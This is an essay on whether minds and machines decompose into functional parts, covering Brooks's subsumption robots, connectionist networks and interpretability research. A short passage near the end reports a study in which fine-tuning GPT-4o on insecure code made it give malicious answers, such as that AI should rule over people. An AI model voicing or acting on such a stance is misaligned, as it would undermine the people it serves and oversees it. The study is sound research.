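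## Brooks: building intelligence from layers that each produce a behaviour

Fodor's hard problem was how a mind settles what to believe before it acts. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots that skip that step. No part of these robots combines all the sensor data into a model of the world, so no part has to interpret such a model.

### Dividing a robot by stage or by activity

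Most robots of the time worked in stages. One part turned sensor readings into a model of the world, another used the model to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. Lycan's face recogniser is organised the same way, with each box passing its output to the next. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that a builder needs a working version of every stage before such a robot can do anything, and that improving one stage often means changing the stages next to it.

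Brooks divided the controller by activity instead. He listed eight levels of competence:

0. avoid touching things;
1. wander about without hitting anything;
2. explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable;
3. build a map and plan routes;
4. notice changes in the surroundings;
5. reason about particular objects and do jobs with them;
6. make and carry out plans to change the world;
7. reason about how objects behave, and adjust plans to suit.

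Each level has its own layer, which connects sensors to motors. The bottom layer is enough to make a complete robot that avoids objects. Once it works, the builder leaves it unchanged and adds the next layer on top. If an upper layer fails to produce an answer in time, the lower ones keep running, and the robot still does something sensible.

Brooks called this the *subsumption architecture*, because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one. A layer consists of small modules joined by wires. Like Block's Coke machine, each module is a *finite state machine* that works from a table of states, but it receives messages instead of coins. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. Modules can also store a few values and do simple calculations, but they share no memory. A message is lost if a newer one arrives before the receiving module has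 used it.

A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways without changing the lower layer's modules. It can *suppress* a module's input by replacing the usual message with its own, or *inhibit* a module's output by blocking the message for a while without replacing it.

### A detour round a person

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, was about as tall as a dining table, with a ring of twelve sonars around its body. With only the bottom layer running, it moved to an empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through a doorway. The second layer made it set off in a new direction about every ten seconds. The third made it head for the most distant point in the room.

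Suppose that Allen is on its way to such a point when someone steps in front of it.

1. Pathplan, a module in the third layer, sends the direction of the goal to Avoid, a module in the second. This suppresses the random directions that Avoid would otherwise receive.
2. In the bottom layer, one module turns the sonar readings into a map of obstacles around the robot. Another treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up all the pushes.
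3. Avoid combines the total push with the direction of the goal and sends the result to the module that turns the robot. This message suppresses one from Runaway, a module in the bottom layer that would simply have made the robot flee.
4. The robot turns and rolls forward. If something is dead ahead, a bottom-layer module called Collide stops it.
5. Another module keeps a running total of the robot's movements, so Pathplan can keep correcting the direction. When the robot is close enough to the goal, Pathplan stops sending directions and the wandering starts again.

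Suppose the goal pulls the robot with 4 units of force, and an obstacle one metre away pushes it with 2. If the person is one metre away, ahead and 45° to the left, the push is 1.4 units backwards and 1.4 to the right. That leaves 2.6 units forwards and 1.4 to the right, so the robot heads about 29° to the right of its goal. At two metres the push is a quarter as strong, and the robot turns by less than 6°.

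The same sum can stop the robot. If a sonar error puts the goal behind a wall, the robot drives towards the wall until the wall's push cancels the goal's pull, which in this example happens about 70 centimetres from the wall. Avoid ignores very small totals, so it sends nothing. Another module, Whenlook, starts a search for a new destination whenever the robot has been idle for a few seconds. Allen therefore gets away from the wall, although no part of it has detected that the goal was out of reach.

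### Herbert and Genghis

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, looked for empty soda cans in offices and brought them back. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours did not send each other messages. One behaviour drove the robot until it faced a can. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them, so Herbert also took a can if a person held it there. It found its way home by rules such as turning left after a southbound door. It used one set of rules when its hand was empty and another when it held a can, and to observers it seemed to be planning a route.

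Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, and the laboratory reported one run in which it completed the whole task. But Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it completing the task without a mistake.

The six-legged walking robot Genghis is better evidence that the method works. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) describes how he built its controller from 57 finite state machines in eight steps, without having to alter what he had already built.

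| Step | Machines added | Total | What the robot gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up | 12 | 12 | Holds its legs in position |
| Simple walk | 20 | 32 | Walks, but pitches and rolls on rough ground |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Eases off a leg that is pressing too hard |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Lifts a leg higher after it has hit something |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Lifts its front legs higher before they hit something |
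| Pitch stabilisation | 2 | 54 | Sags less when it tilts forwards or backwards |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something warm moves nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Turns towards the movement and follows it |

None of these machines contains a description of walking. When a leg goes up, a machine belonging to that leg swings it forward. Another machine adds up how far forward or backward all six legs are and nudges them until the sum is zero. If one leg swings forward by 25°, the sum returns to zero when the other five have each moved back 5°. Those five feet are on the ground, so the body moves forward. Then the raised leg comes down, and another goes up.

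One more machine lets the robot follow a person. It shortens the backswing of the legs on the side where the infrared sensors detect movement, which turns the robot toward that side. The machines that drive the legs receive no messages about people or following.

Brooks claims that walking needs very little central coordination, but still some. One machine sets the order in which the legs lift, and swapping it for another changes the robot's gait.

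### Are the homunculi gone?

Brooks gave the general argument in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). A robot needs a central model of the world only if some part of it has to consult the model before acting. No part has to if each layer picks up the few features that matter to its own activity and uses them directly. To locate a wall, the robot can check its sensors again, so the world serves as its own model. Observers may say that the robot has a goal and a picture of the room, but Brooks thought that this described how its behaviour looks from outside, not anything stored inside it.

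This removes one homunculus, the reader of the central model, but not every inner reader. Allen's bottom layer makes a map of nearby obstacles, which at least two modules use. These modules can be very simple because the map is already centred on the robot. Collide, for example, only has to check whether anything is straight ahead. This is the trade-off Dennett described, in which work done early makes later work easier. Brooks objected to symbols for objects and facts that the whole system could use, not to partial representations of this kind.

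He also talked about his modules much as Dennett talked about homunculi. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* ends by describing the controller as "a system of agents each busy with their own solipsist world". Brooks could safely talk this way because each agent was a machine with a handful of states and he had designed all the wiring. Allen and Genghis easily meet Figdor's three requirements, because their parts do different and simpler jobs than the whole robot and need no intelligence. They would also satisfy Cummins, because we can analyse Allen's exploring into picking a direction, adjusting it to avoid obstacles and turning the wheels.

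So I think Brooks still divided the work, but in a different way. An advantage of his division is that nothing in Allen has to choose between fleeing and exploring, because the wiring determines which message overrides the other. This avoids Ryle's regress about choosing the right rule, but only because Brooks made the choice when he built the robot.

The disadvantage is that the top layer on Brooks's list, which reasons about how objects behave and adjusts plans to suit, would contain most of the intelligence we wanted to explain. The lower layers would handle steering and balancing, but the top layer would still have the good judgement of Attneave's homunculus, minus the eyesight and motor control. The 1986 robot reached only level 2, and even there it used a simple sonar routine in place of the unfinished vision system. Brooks expected the higher levels to follow. Evolution took far longer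 to produce animals that could see and move about than to get from those animals to people who reason, so he inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once seeing and moving are in place.

### Tea for several people

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted this in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He took Brooks to be suggesting that about 97% of what people do requires no concepts. On Kirsh's account, having a concept means being able to pick out something that different things share and combine it freely with other ideas. Someone with the concept of red understands that apples and paint can both be red, and can consider whether a thing would look better red.

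Kirsh concedes much of Brooks's case. Even a jigsaw, which seems to require reasoning, can be done without thinking ahead, because a piece either fits or it doesn't, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. If we can't tell which of five pieces fits a gap, we try one. The gap shows us which edge to look at, and the skill lies in looking. Kirsh calls behaviour like this *situation-determined*, and it can be far more complicated than a reflex.

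It works only where the things in front of us settle what to do next. Kirsh lists several kinds of activity where they don't:

- dealing with other people, whose behaviour we have to predict;
- preparing for things we can't yet see;
- following a new recipe or taking advice, which usually isn't phrased from our own point of view;
- solving a problem in advance, such as how much paper a parcel needs; and
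- talking, playing music and other activities that nothing in the surroundings dictates.

His best example is making tea for guests. Pouring and stirring may need nothing more sophisticated than one of Brooks's layers. But someone also has to put out enough cups, boil enough water, and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour.

A defender of Brooks could answer part of this. A robot could carry one cup to each person it sees without a cup, going back to the kitchen until everyone has one. It would make a lot of trips, but it would never need to count. This fails if the guests haven't arrived yet, because the robot has nobody to look at. I think the real difficulty is that using the world as its own model works only for the part of the world within reach of the sensors, and people constantly act on things that are somewhere else or haven't happened yet.

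However, memory for absent things needn't involve concepts. Kirsh allows that a finite state machine stores information in its state and so can cope with a simple future. But he thinks such machines become unreliable when there are many possible futures that call for different actions, and he doubts that anything could weigh these up without concepts to simplify the world. He also argues that the right way to recover from a failure varies so much from case to case that a machine would need a vast number of states, and a designer who wired them all in would have used concepts to do it. His other examples support him. A robot hand that closes on a can when it detects a streak of red will be no use with a coffee cup, though the two tasks are similar. A hungry robot could open the fridge and let its strongest need choose among the contents, but it couldn't turn down a nasty breakfast in exchange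 for a voucher for a five-course lunch.

Brooks also thought that remembering and reasoning were too slow for most of what we do. Kirsh replies that when we speak, we choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, and nobody doubts that this involves concepts. He also answers the argument from evolution: higher mental skills may have developed quickly because people with language can teach each other what they have learned, which is much faster than genetic change. If so, the short time is weak evidence that reasoning is simple.

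### Planners on top of reflexes

Engineers had trouble with subsumption on tasks much simpler than a tea party. Gat quotes a 1991 critique whose author had tried the method and found that the layers weren't independent enough. Because an upper layer interferes with the inner workings of a lower one, a small change at the bottom can force the builder to redesign everything above it. The lower layer should also sometimes take priority over the upper one, and two situations that produce similar sensor readings may call for different actions.

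One remedy was to let higher layers advise lower ones rather than override them. Tooth, a robot from 1989 about the size of a sheet of paper, worked this way. It reliably picked up styrofoam cups and took them to a light bulb over dozens of trials, using about 4,000 bytes of memory. But nobody could give Tooth a different job without rewriting its program.

Around 1990, three groups working more or less independently arrived at the same solution, a three-layer controller. Gat explains the number of layers by what information each one has to store.

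| Layer | What it does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall | As little as possible |
| Sequencer | Chooses which behaviour to run next | What has happened so far |
| Deliberator | Plans, and does anything else that takes a long time | Predictions about what will happen |

The old robots that worked in stages failed because their stored information went out of date. The world changed while they were planning, or one step went wrong and the robot carried on with the next. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop. But a robot that stores nothing can drive into a wall it detected a moment before, because a sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and never return. With three layers, the fast behaviours can rely on fresh readings while the slower parts keep track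 of things that change less.

The behaviours in the bottom layer also have to detect their own failures. Gat thinks engineers can't build a behaviour that never fails on a real robot, but they can build one that reports when it has failed. The sequencer can then try something else. Each part can stay simple because another part handles its failures.

This design incorporates Kirsh's main point and keeps Brooks's discovery that much of the work needs no plan. For a homuncular functionalist, though, the deliberator is still the hard part to explain. Gat puts no restrictions on how it works, so the three-layer design specifies where planning happens but doesn't discharge the planner by breaking it into simpler parts.

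### Layers that engineers train

Robots controlled by trained neural networks still have layers, and speed is now the usual reason for separating them. In February 2025 the robot maker Figure announced Helix, a controller for its humanoid robots. A large network processes images and language seven to nine times a second, while a much smaller one sets the movements of the arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second. Early in 2026 Figure added a third network beneath these, which handles balance and runs a thousand times a second. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, is closer to Gat's scheme. One model breaks a job, such as sorting rubbish, into steps and passes each one in ordinary language to a second model that moves the robot.

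Robots still use a fast layer like Brooks's, which keeps acting on fresh sensor readings while slower parts catch up. His division by activity has mostly disappeared, since the same small network in Helix handles whatever the robot is doing. His objection to a shared internal description also has less influence now. The large network in Helix condenses the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers, which the small network needs to produce the right actions.

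The list is an inner message with an inner reader, but it differs from the messages in Allen because Brooks decided what each of those would do. Figure's engineers chose to have two networks, but training them together determined what the large network puts into the list and how the small one uses it. The engineers know which network sends the list, but they would have to study the trained networks to find out whether any part of it stands for the cup.

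## The connectionist case against functional parts

Since the 1980s, connectionists have argued that a trained network may contain no part that stands for a cup, or for any other single thing. If minds work like that, a system can have a capacity without any subcapacities we would recognise, and trying to break it into simpler agents would fail because it contains none.

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, and each connection has a *weight*, which is positive if activity in one unit raises activity in the next and negative if it lowers it. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and a fixed number called a *bias*, and squeezes the total into a range such as 0 to 1. With inputs of 1, 0 and 1, weights of 0.5, −2 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.2, the total is 0.6, which a common squeezing function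 turns into about 0.65. Input units get their numbers from outside, output units give the answer, and *hidden* units lie in between. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random weights, repeatedly compares the network's answers with the right ones, and changes every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

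Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network called Network A to judge whether sixteen sentences about animals are true. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the input units encode the animal and the other eight encode the feature.

| Sentence | Code for the animal | Code for the feature | Right answer |
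|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fleas | 11001100 | 00111111 | True |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | False |

After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales."

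Network A stores everything it learned in 73 numbers: 64 weights from the input units to the hidden units, four from the hidden units to the output, and five biases. No weight stands for a single sentence, because different sentences share parts of their codes. All three animal codes begin with 11, so the eight weights from the first two input units affect all sixteen answers. Only the code for dogs ends in 11, but the weights from the two units for those digits affect the answers to all six sentences about dogs. Every sentence then passes through the same four hidden units. Connectionists call this a *distributed representation*: many units together represent each sentence, and each unit also helps to represent other sentences.

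Older models of memory kept each fact in its own place, so a theorist could delete one fact and leave the rest alone. We ordinarily think of beliefs in the same way. Ramsey and colleagues imagine Inspector Clouseau hearing a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used. In Network A, it makes no clear sense to ask which stored fact led to an answer, because the same weights store all the facts and produce every answer. Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that human memory works like this, but they conclude that if it does, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

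To strengthen the point, they trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and they say it is senseless to ask which differences encode the added sentence. Their table of codes suggests otherwise. The code for eggs is 11001000, and no other feature's code has a 1 in either of the first two places. The eight weights from those two input units therefore don't affect Network B's answers to the other sixteen sentences. Large enough changes to these weights could switch each hidden unit fully on or off when the network receives "Fish have eggs", which is enough to change its answer to "false" without changing the others.

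That is an accident of the coding, and it wouldn't happen if the feature "eggs" shared all its input units with other features. But it shows how easily a separable piece can go unnoticed, even in a network of 73 numbers. Ramsey and colleagues admit that discovering a hidden system that stored each fact separately would "seriously" undermine their argument, but they say it is up to their critics to find one.

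Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that sentence. In Network A, its hidden units are then at 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent of full activity. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the pattern disappears with the next input, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. If the belief is instead the network's disposition to produce the pattern, it lasts, but it can't be active in one inference and idle in another. Frances Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to the conclusion itself. She points out that quantum physics doesn't count tables and chairs among its basic objects, yet nobody infers that they don't exist.

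For homuncular functionalism, it matters more whether the network has parts with separate jobs than whether it has separate beliefs. Lycan's face recogniser has a librarian that compares a new code with stored ones. Network A has no stored codes, so it has no librarian, and "find the entry on dogs" isn't one of its subcapacities. It might still have others. For example, one hidden unit might mostly distinguish fish from mammals. Ramsey and colleagues say that the hidden units in such networks have no comfortable interpretation, but they didn't silence the units one at a time to see which answers changed.

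### Below the level of concepts

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) gave a more general reason to expect functional analysis to fall short. He placed the exact account of a network at a level between concepts and neurons, where the network's numbers correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task.

In his example, the pattern for a cup of coffee includes units for an upright container, a porcelain surface, a finger-sized handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. If we take away the features of an empty cup, we are left with hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. This is the network's representation of coffee, but only of coffee in a cup. If we started with a can of ground coffee, nothing about hot liquid or porcelain would remain. No single item means "coffee"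 in every context, so a rule about coffee that requires such an item could not apply exactly.

Smolensky also described a network that answers questions about an electric circuit with two resistors in series. If the battery supplies 12 volts and each resistor is 2 ohms, the current is 3 amps and each resistor takes 6 volts. Raising one resistor to 4 ohms lowers the current to 2 amps, and the voltages become 4 and 8. When asked what happens if a resistance goes up, the network correctly gives the direction of each change, although Ohm's law isn't stored anywhere in it. It has many soft constraints on which changes go together, and its answers agree with Ohm's law when the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time. When it has little time or the question is contradictory, it still gives a sensible answer, which a system that only applied the law would not.

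Smolensky compared the two levels to classical and quantum mechanics. Describing the network as applying Ohm's law is accurate in good conditions but wrong in detail otherwise. According to a later paper, Smolensky called his approach *sub*symbolic rather than *non*symbolic because he expected symbols to reappear in a more abstract description of the same system.

This is a weaker challenge to functional parts than it first seems, since an approximate explanation can still be a good one. Newton's theory gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong but explains nearly everything else about how the planets move. Smolensky's view is still a problem for Lycan, who wanted to be able to describe a part as failing at its job. Smolensky says, in a passage quoted by Ramsey and colleagues, that when a network fails, we can't generally trace the failure "to any particular state or state component". A psychologist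 who breaks a child's arithmetic into parts expects to be able to trace the mistake to one of them when the child forgets to carry.

### Parts that never take turns

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder (1995) attacked a different assumption, that the parts of a mind work in turn and pass on finished results. His example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. A programmer today might write a routine that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates how far to move the steam valve, moves it, and starts again. A separate homunculus could do each step. Watt's governor instead has a spindle that turns with the engine and carries two hinged, weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve as they rise.

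Nothing in this device waits for anything else to finish. The speed of the engine affects the angle of the arms while the angle affects the speed. Van Gelder described the arms with a differential equation:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r is friction. The equation gives the acceleration of the angle, θ″. The rotation throws the arms out, gravity pulls them down, and friction slows them. They come to rest where the rotation and gravity balance, at cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). If the arms are half a metre long, this angle is about 60° when the spindle turns once a second and about 70° at 1.2 turns a second.

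But just after the engine speeds up from 1 to 1.2, the arms are still near 60° and moving, so their angle doesn't match the speed at that moment. Van Gelder concluded that "the angle represents the speed" is too simple a description of how the two interact, and that the governor contains no homunculi.

Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, replies that the governor does have functional parts, in the only sense that matters for explaining it. The flywheel turns, the arms rise and fall with its speed, and the linkage moves the valve. These are different jobs, and we explain why the governor needs the arms by saying that they turn speed into something a linkage can use. Van Gelder's mathematics supports Bechtel, because he derived it by analysing the governor into parts. To write the equation for the arms, he supposed that they weren't connected to the valve, so that he could treat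 the engine's speed as fixed, and then put the connection back.

Bechtel grants that the governor's parts don't match the steps of the programmer's routine. No part compares the speed with a target, although comparing seems essential to the task. Someone who had listed the subcapacities in advance and then looked for a part to match each one would have wrongly concluded that the governor had no functional parts.

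The feedback also affects whether the engine settles at a steady speed. If there is too little friction, or the linkage reacts too strongly, the engine keeps speeding up and slowing down. We can't tell which will happen by studying the arms or the engine alone. But Cummins had never required his parts to act in turn, and he thought that an analysis explained more when the organisation was complex, as it is in the governor.

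### When a system comes apart

If parts can constantly affect one another and still have separate jobs, we need a way to tell when a system has parts worth looking for. Simon proposed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems we can understand are *nearly decomposable*, which means that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts.

He used the example of heat in an insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves every ten minutes, while one between two rooms halves every ten hours.

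| Time | Room A, cubicle 1 | Room A, cubicle 2 | Room B, cubicle 1 | Room B, cubicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24° | 16° | 14° | 6° |
| 1 hour | 19.7° | 19.6° | 10.4° | 10.3° |
| 10 hours | 17.5° | 17.5° | 12.5° | 12.5° |
| 3 days | 15° | 15° | 15° | 15° |

To predict the first hour, we can study each room almost independently of the other. To predict the next three days, we need only the average temperature of each room. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions between cubicles, we would have to follow all four cubicle temperatures at once, and in a building with a thousand cubicles we would have to follow a thousand. Simon suspected that complex systems without this structure may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

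In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson asked how scientists find the parts of a system and when the search fails. Scientists often begin by assigning a whole capacity to one part, as the surgeon Paul Broca did in 1861 when he placed articulate speech in a region of the frontal cortex. Later evidence leads them to divide the capacity, as Carl Wernicke did in 1874 when he assigned different language tasks to different areas. Then researchers discover feedback between the areas. Bechtel and Richardson call the result an *integrated system*. Its parts influence one another, but each is still independent enough for us to say what it does. Decomposition fails when the parts lack even this independence and the system's behaviour depends almost entirely on how they are connected. The parts may then all do the same simple thing, such as adding up inputs, and none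 of them performs a recognisable step in the task. Bechtel and Richardson thought that some connectionist networks were like this.

Counting connections won't tell us whether a system has reached that point. Bechtel cites a map of the macaque visual system that lists 32 areas and roughly 300 connections between them, about a third of the 992 possible. Yet some areas deal mainly with colour and others with shape or movement. A system can also have functional parts without meeting Simon's condition of near-decomposability. A governor's arms and the engine strongly affect each other, as they are meant to, but their jobs are still easy to tell apart. Near-decomposability makes parts easier to find, and a network that lacks it may need experiments that silence one piece at a time.

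### Is the network only the hardware?

Fodor thought connectionists had mistaken the hardware for the mind. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this *systematicity*. If thoughts are built from symbols as sentences are built from words, systematicity is easy to explain, because the second thought has the same pieces in different places. But a network could be able to understand one sentence and not the other.

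Network A is an example of what they meant. Its first eight input units represent animals and its last eight represent features. If we put the code for dogs into the last eight, nothing the network has learned about dogs applies, because that knowledge is in the weights from the first eight.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network that doesn't combine symbols doesn't explain systematicity, while one that does merely *implements* a classical system, the way relays implement an adding machine, so psychologists can go on studying the symbols. A homuncular functionalist would welcome the second result, because the parts would still be there in a higher-level description of the network.

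Engineers have since made the first half of the dilemma hard to defend. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary neural network on a long series of small made-up languages, and it then combined new words about as systematically as people do. Today's language models also correctly distinguish who loves whom. But these results don't show which half of the dilemma such networks escape, because a network that behaves systematically may have learned to combine something like symbols, or it may have learned something that nobody has described yet. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed we could tell the difference from the design, but a trained network's design doesn't show which of these it has learned.

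### Parts whose jobs change

Lycan replied to the connectionists in "Homuncular Functionalism Meets PDP" (1991). PDP, or "parallel distributed processing", is another name for connectionism. He saw no conflict between the two views, which fits his picture of the mind as having many levels. A unit that adds up its inputs is about as simple as a homunculus can be. Networks might implement the analyser or the librarian, just as chemicals implement the light meter.

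The reply works if networks fill in the lower levels of a mind that has recognisable parts higher up, but not if the mind is one large network with nothing between the whole and its units. Lycan could hardly accept that such a network has a mind, because he used the same lack of intermediate parts to argue against Block's nation having one. On his view, then, whether a connectionist system has a mind depends partly on whether it has parts of intermediate size.

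The philosopher Daniel Burnston offers a way to find functional parts where they seem to be missing. He argues that neuroscientists too often expect a brain area to have the same function in every context, when its function can vary and still be real. The standard example of a specialised area is MT, which responds to the direction of motion. But many of its cells also respond to depth, and stimulating them can change a monkey's judgement of how far away something is.

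In 2008, Syed Chowdhury and Gregory DeAngelis temporarily shut down the visual area MT in monkeys that had learned to tell near objects from far ones. The monkeys then did very badly at the task. But after they had learned to judge much finer differences in depth, shutting down MT no longer affected how well they did the original task. The cells in MT still responded to depth as before, so the rest of the brain had apparently stopped relying on them. Whether MT seems to be "for" judging depth therefore depends on what the monkey has learned.

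If functions can vary like this, a weight in Network A might help with many sentences and still have a function, perhaps a different one for each kind of sentence. Cummins could easily accept this, because he had already tied a part's function to a particular analysis of a particular system. But "it does something different each time" could be said of any part of any system, so Burnston's proposal is useful only when someone can predict which function a part will have in which context. We could now do this for MT by finding out what the monkey has learned.

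Researchers who look inside today's networks have moved in a similar direction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that single neurons, and even larger built-in components, often fail to match any clear role, so researchers look for parts that are spread over many neurons. They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts, since the best division for predicting its mistakes may not be the best one for controlling what it does. That view is reasonable, but homuncular functionalism says the mind *is* a hierarchy of parts, which requires some of those divisions to be more than convenient.

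### Explaining a network by its training

In "What does it mean to understand a neural network?" (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording gave the newest form of the connectionist case, arguing that we should stop looking for parts and explain a network by how it came about. A programmer needs fewer than a hundred lines of code to write a network that learns to recognise objects, because the code specifies only the network's structure, its goal and the rule for changing its weights. The network learns the rest from examples. Once trained, it has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could summarise what those weights do in a form a person could take in. They conjectured that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists would learn more from studying how brains develop and learn than from cataloguing what the cells in an adult brain respond to.

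Their proposal supplies a common feature that Ramsey and colleagues thought was missing. They could find nothing in the weights that networks A and B shared with other networks storing the information that dogs have fur. But somebody trained all these networks on the sentence "Dogs have fur" until they got it right, and this lets us predict how the next such network will answer.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should rule over people. This didn't happen when the training examples were the same except that the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The difference in training therefore explains the difference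 in behaviour, and finding this explanation didn't require examining the inside of the network.

Others now defend parts of the same position. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms inside AI systems is misguided, partly because a terabyte-sized model may never have an explanation short enough for anyone to grasp. They share Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about small parts but propose a different alternative, which is to study large-scale patterns in a model's activity. Williams and colleagues reply to the charge of reductionism that mechanisms exist at many levels, and the smallest needn't be the most important. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues are closer to Lillicrap and Kording. Their 2025 position paper, "You Are What You Eat", argues that we need to understand how structure in the training data produces structure in the model.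 But one of their reasons is that training alone doesn't distinguish between networks that do equally well on the same training data, work differently inside, and then behave differently on something new.

Network A illustrates the problem on a small scale. It classified "cats have legs" as true without being trained on that sentence, and two explanations fit its training. It may have learned that dogs have legs and that cats are otherwise much like dogs. Or it may have relied on having learned that cats have fleas, because the code for legs (00111100) differs from the code for fleas (00111111) in only two places. In that case, it had learned nothing about what cats are like. To decide between the explanations, someone would have to train a new network with different codes or find out what the four hidden units are doing.

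Explaining a capacity by its history also leaves open how it works, which is the question Dennett and Cummins were trying to answer. Dennett compared natural selection and learning to an engineer who wires a circuit, and he still wanted to know how the circuit works. The experiment on insecure code similarly left open why training on code would affect what a model says about ruling people. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a direction in the model's internal activity that became stronger after this kind of training and was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they suppressed it, the model gave malicious answers less often.

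## Do trained networks have parts with separate jobs?

Researchers who look for functional parts in a network often start with single units, because a unit is easy to silence. But a network can have separate parts that no test of single units will reveal. Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, a and b. Its first unit carries (a + b)/√2 and its second carries (a − b)/√2. Later layers can recover a by adding the two units and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2. If a is 3 and b is 1, we get these results:

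| What we do | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| Silence unit 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Silence unit 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove a | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove b | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 | 0 |

Silencing either unit disrupts both quantities, so someone who tested only units would wrongly conclude that the network can't process a and b separately. If we plot the activity with one axis for each unit, a and b lie along two other axes, which are also at right angles to each other. If we rotate the plot to line up with those axes, we can set either quantity to zero without changing the other.

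Neuroscientists say that a neuron has *mixed selectivity* when it responds to a combination of features or tasks, as both of these units do. Mixed selectivity is common in trained networks. The example shows that networks with mixed selectivity can still have functional parts, although many researchers have taken it as evidence that they don't.

Rotation can't give every feature its own axis if a network represents more features than it has units, which is called *superposition*. Two units can carry three features, for instance, if the features' directions are 120° apart. Suppose a later layer measures how far the activity extends in each direction and counts negative results as zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the measurements are 1, −½ and −½, so the layer detects only that feature. If two features are present, each measures only ½. If all three are present, they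 cancel out and the layer detects nothing. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

### Clusters in some networks and not in others

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks to do 20 small tasks each, like those neuroscientists give monkeys, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The networks were *recurrent*, meaning that their units feed back into one another, so activity can continue after the stimulus has gone. In many of the networks, the units formed clusters. Silencing one cluster impaired performance on a group of related tasks and had little effect on the others.

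Whether clusters appeared depended mainly on the function that turned each unit's total input into its activity. Clusters were common with *softplus*, which never gives a negative number, and rare with *tanh*, which gives numbers between −1 and 1. Because Yang and colleagues had looked for groups of units, the tanh networks seemed to have no functional parts.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that tanh networks have similar clusters after all, but that the clusters don't line up with the units. They suggest that a network keeps computations from interfering with each other by giving them patterns of activity at right angles. Two patterns are at right angles if multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the results gives zero. If activity can't be negative, the patterns must have no active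 unit in common, as with (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1). Patterns that share active units can also be at right angles if activity can be negative, as in tanh networks. An example is (1, 1) and (1, −1).

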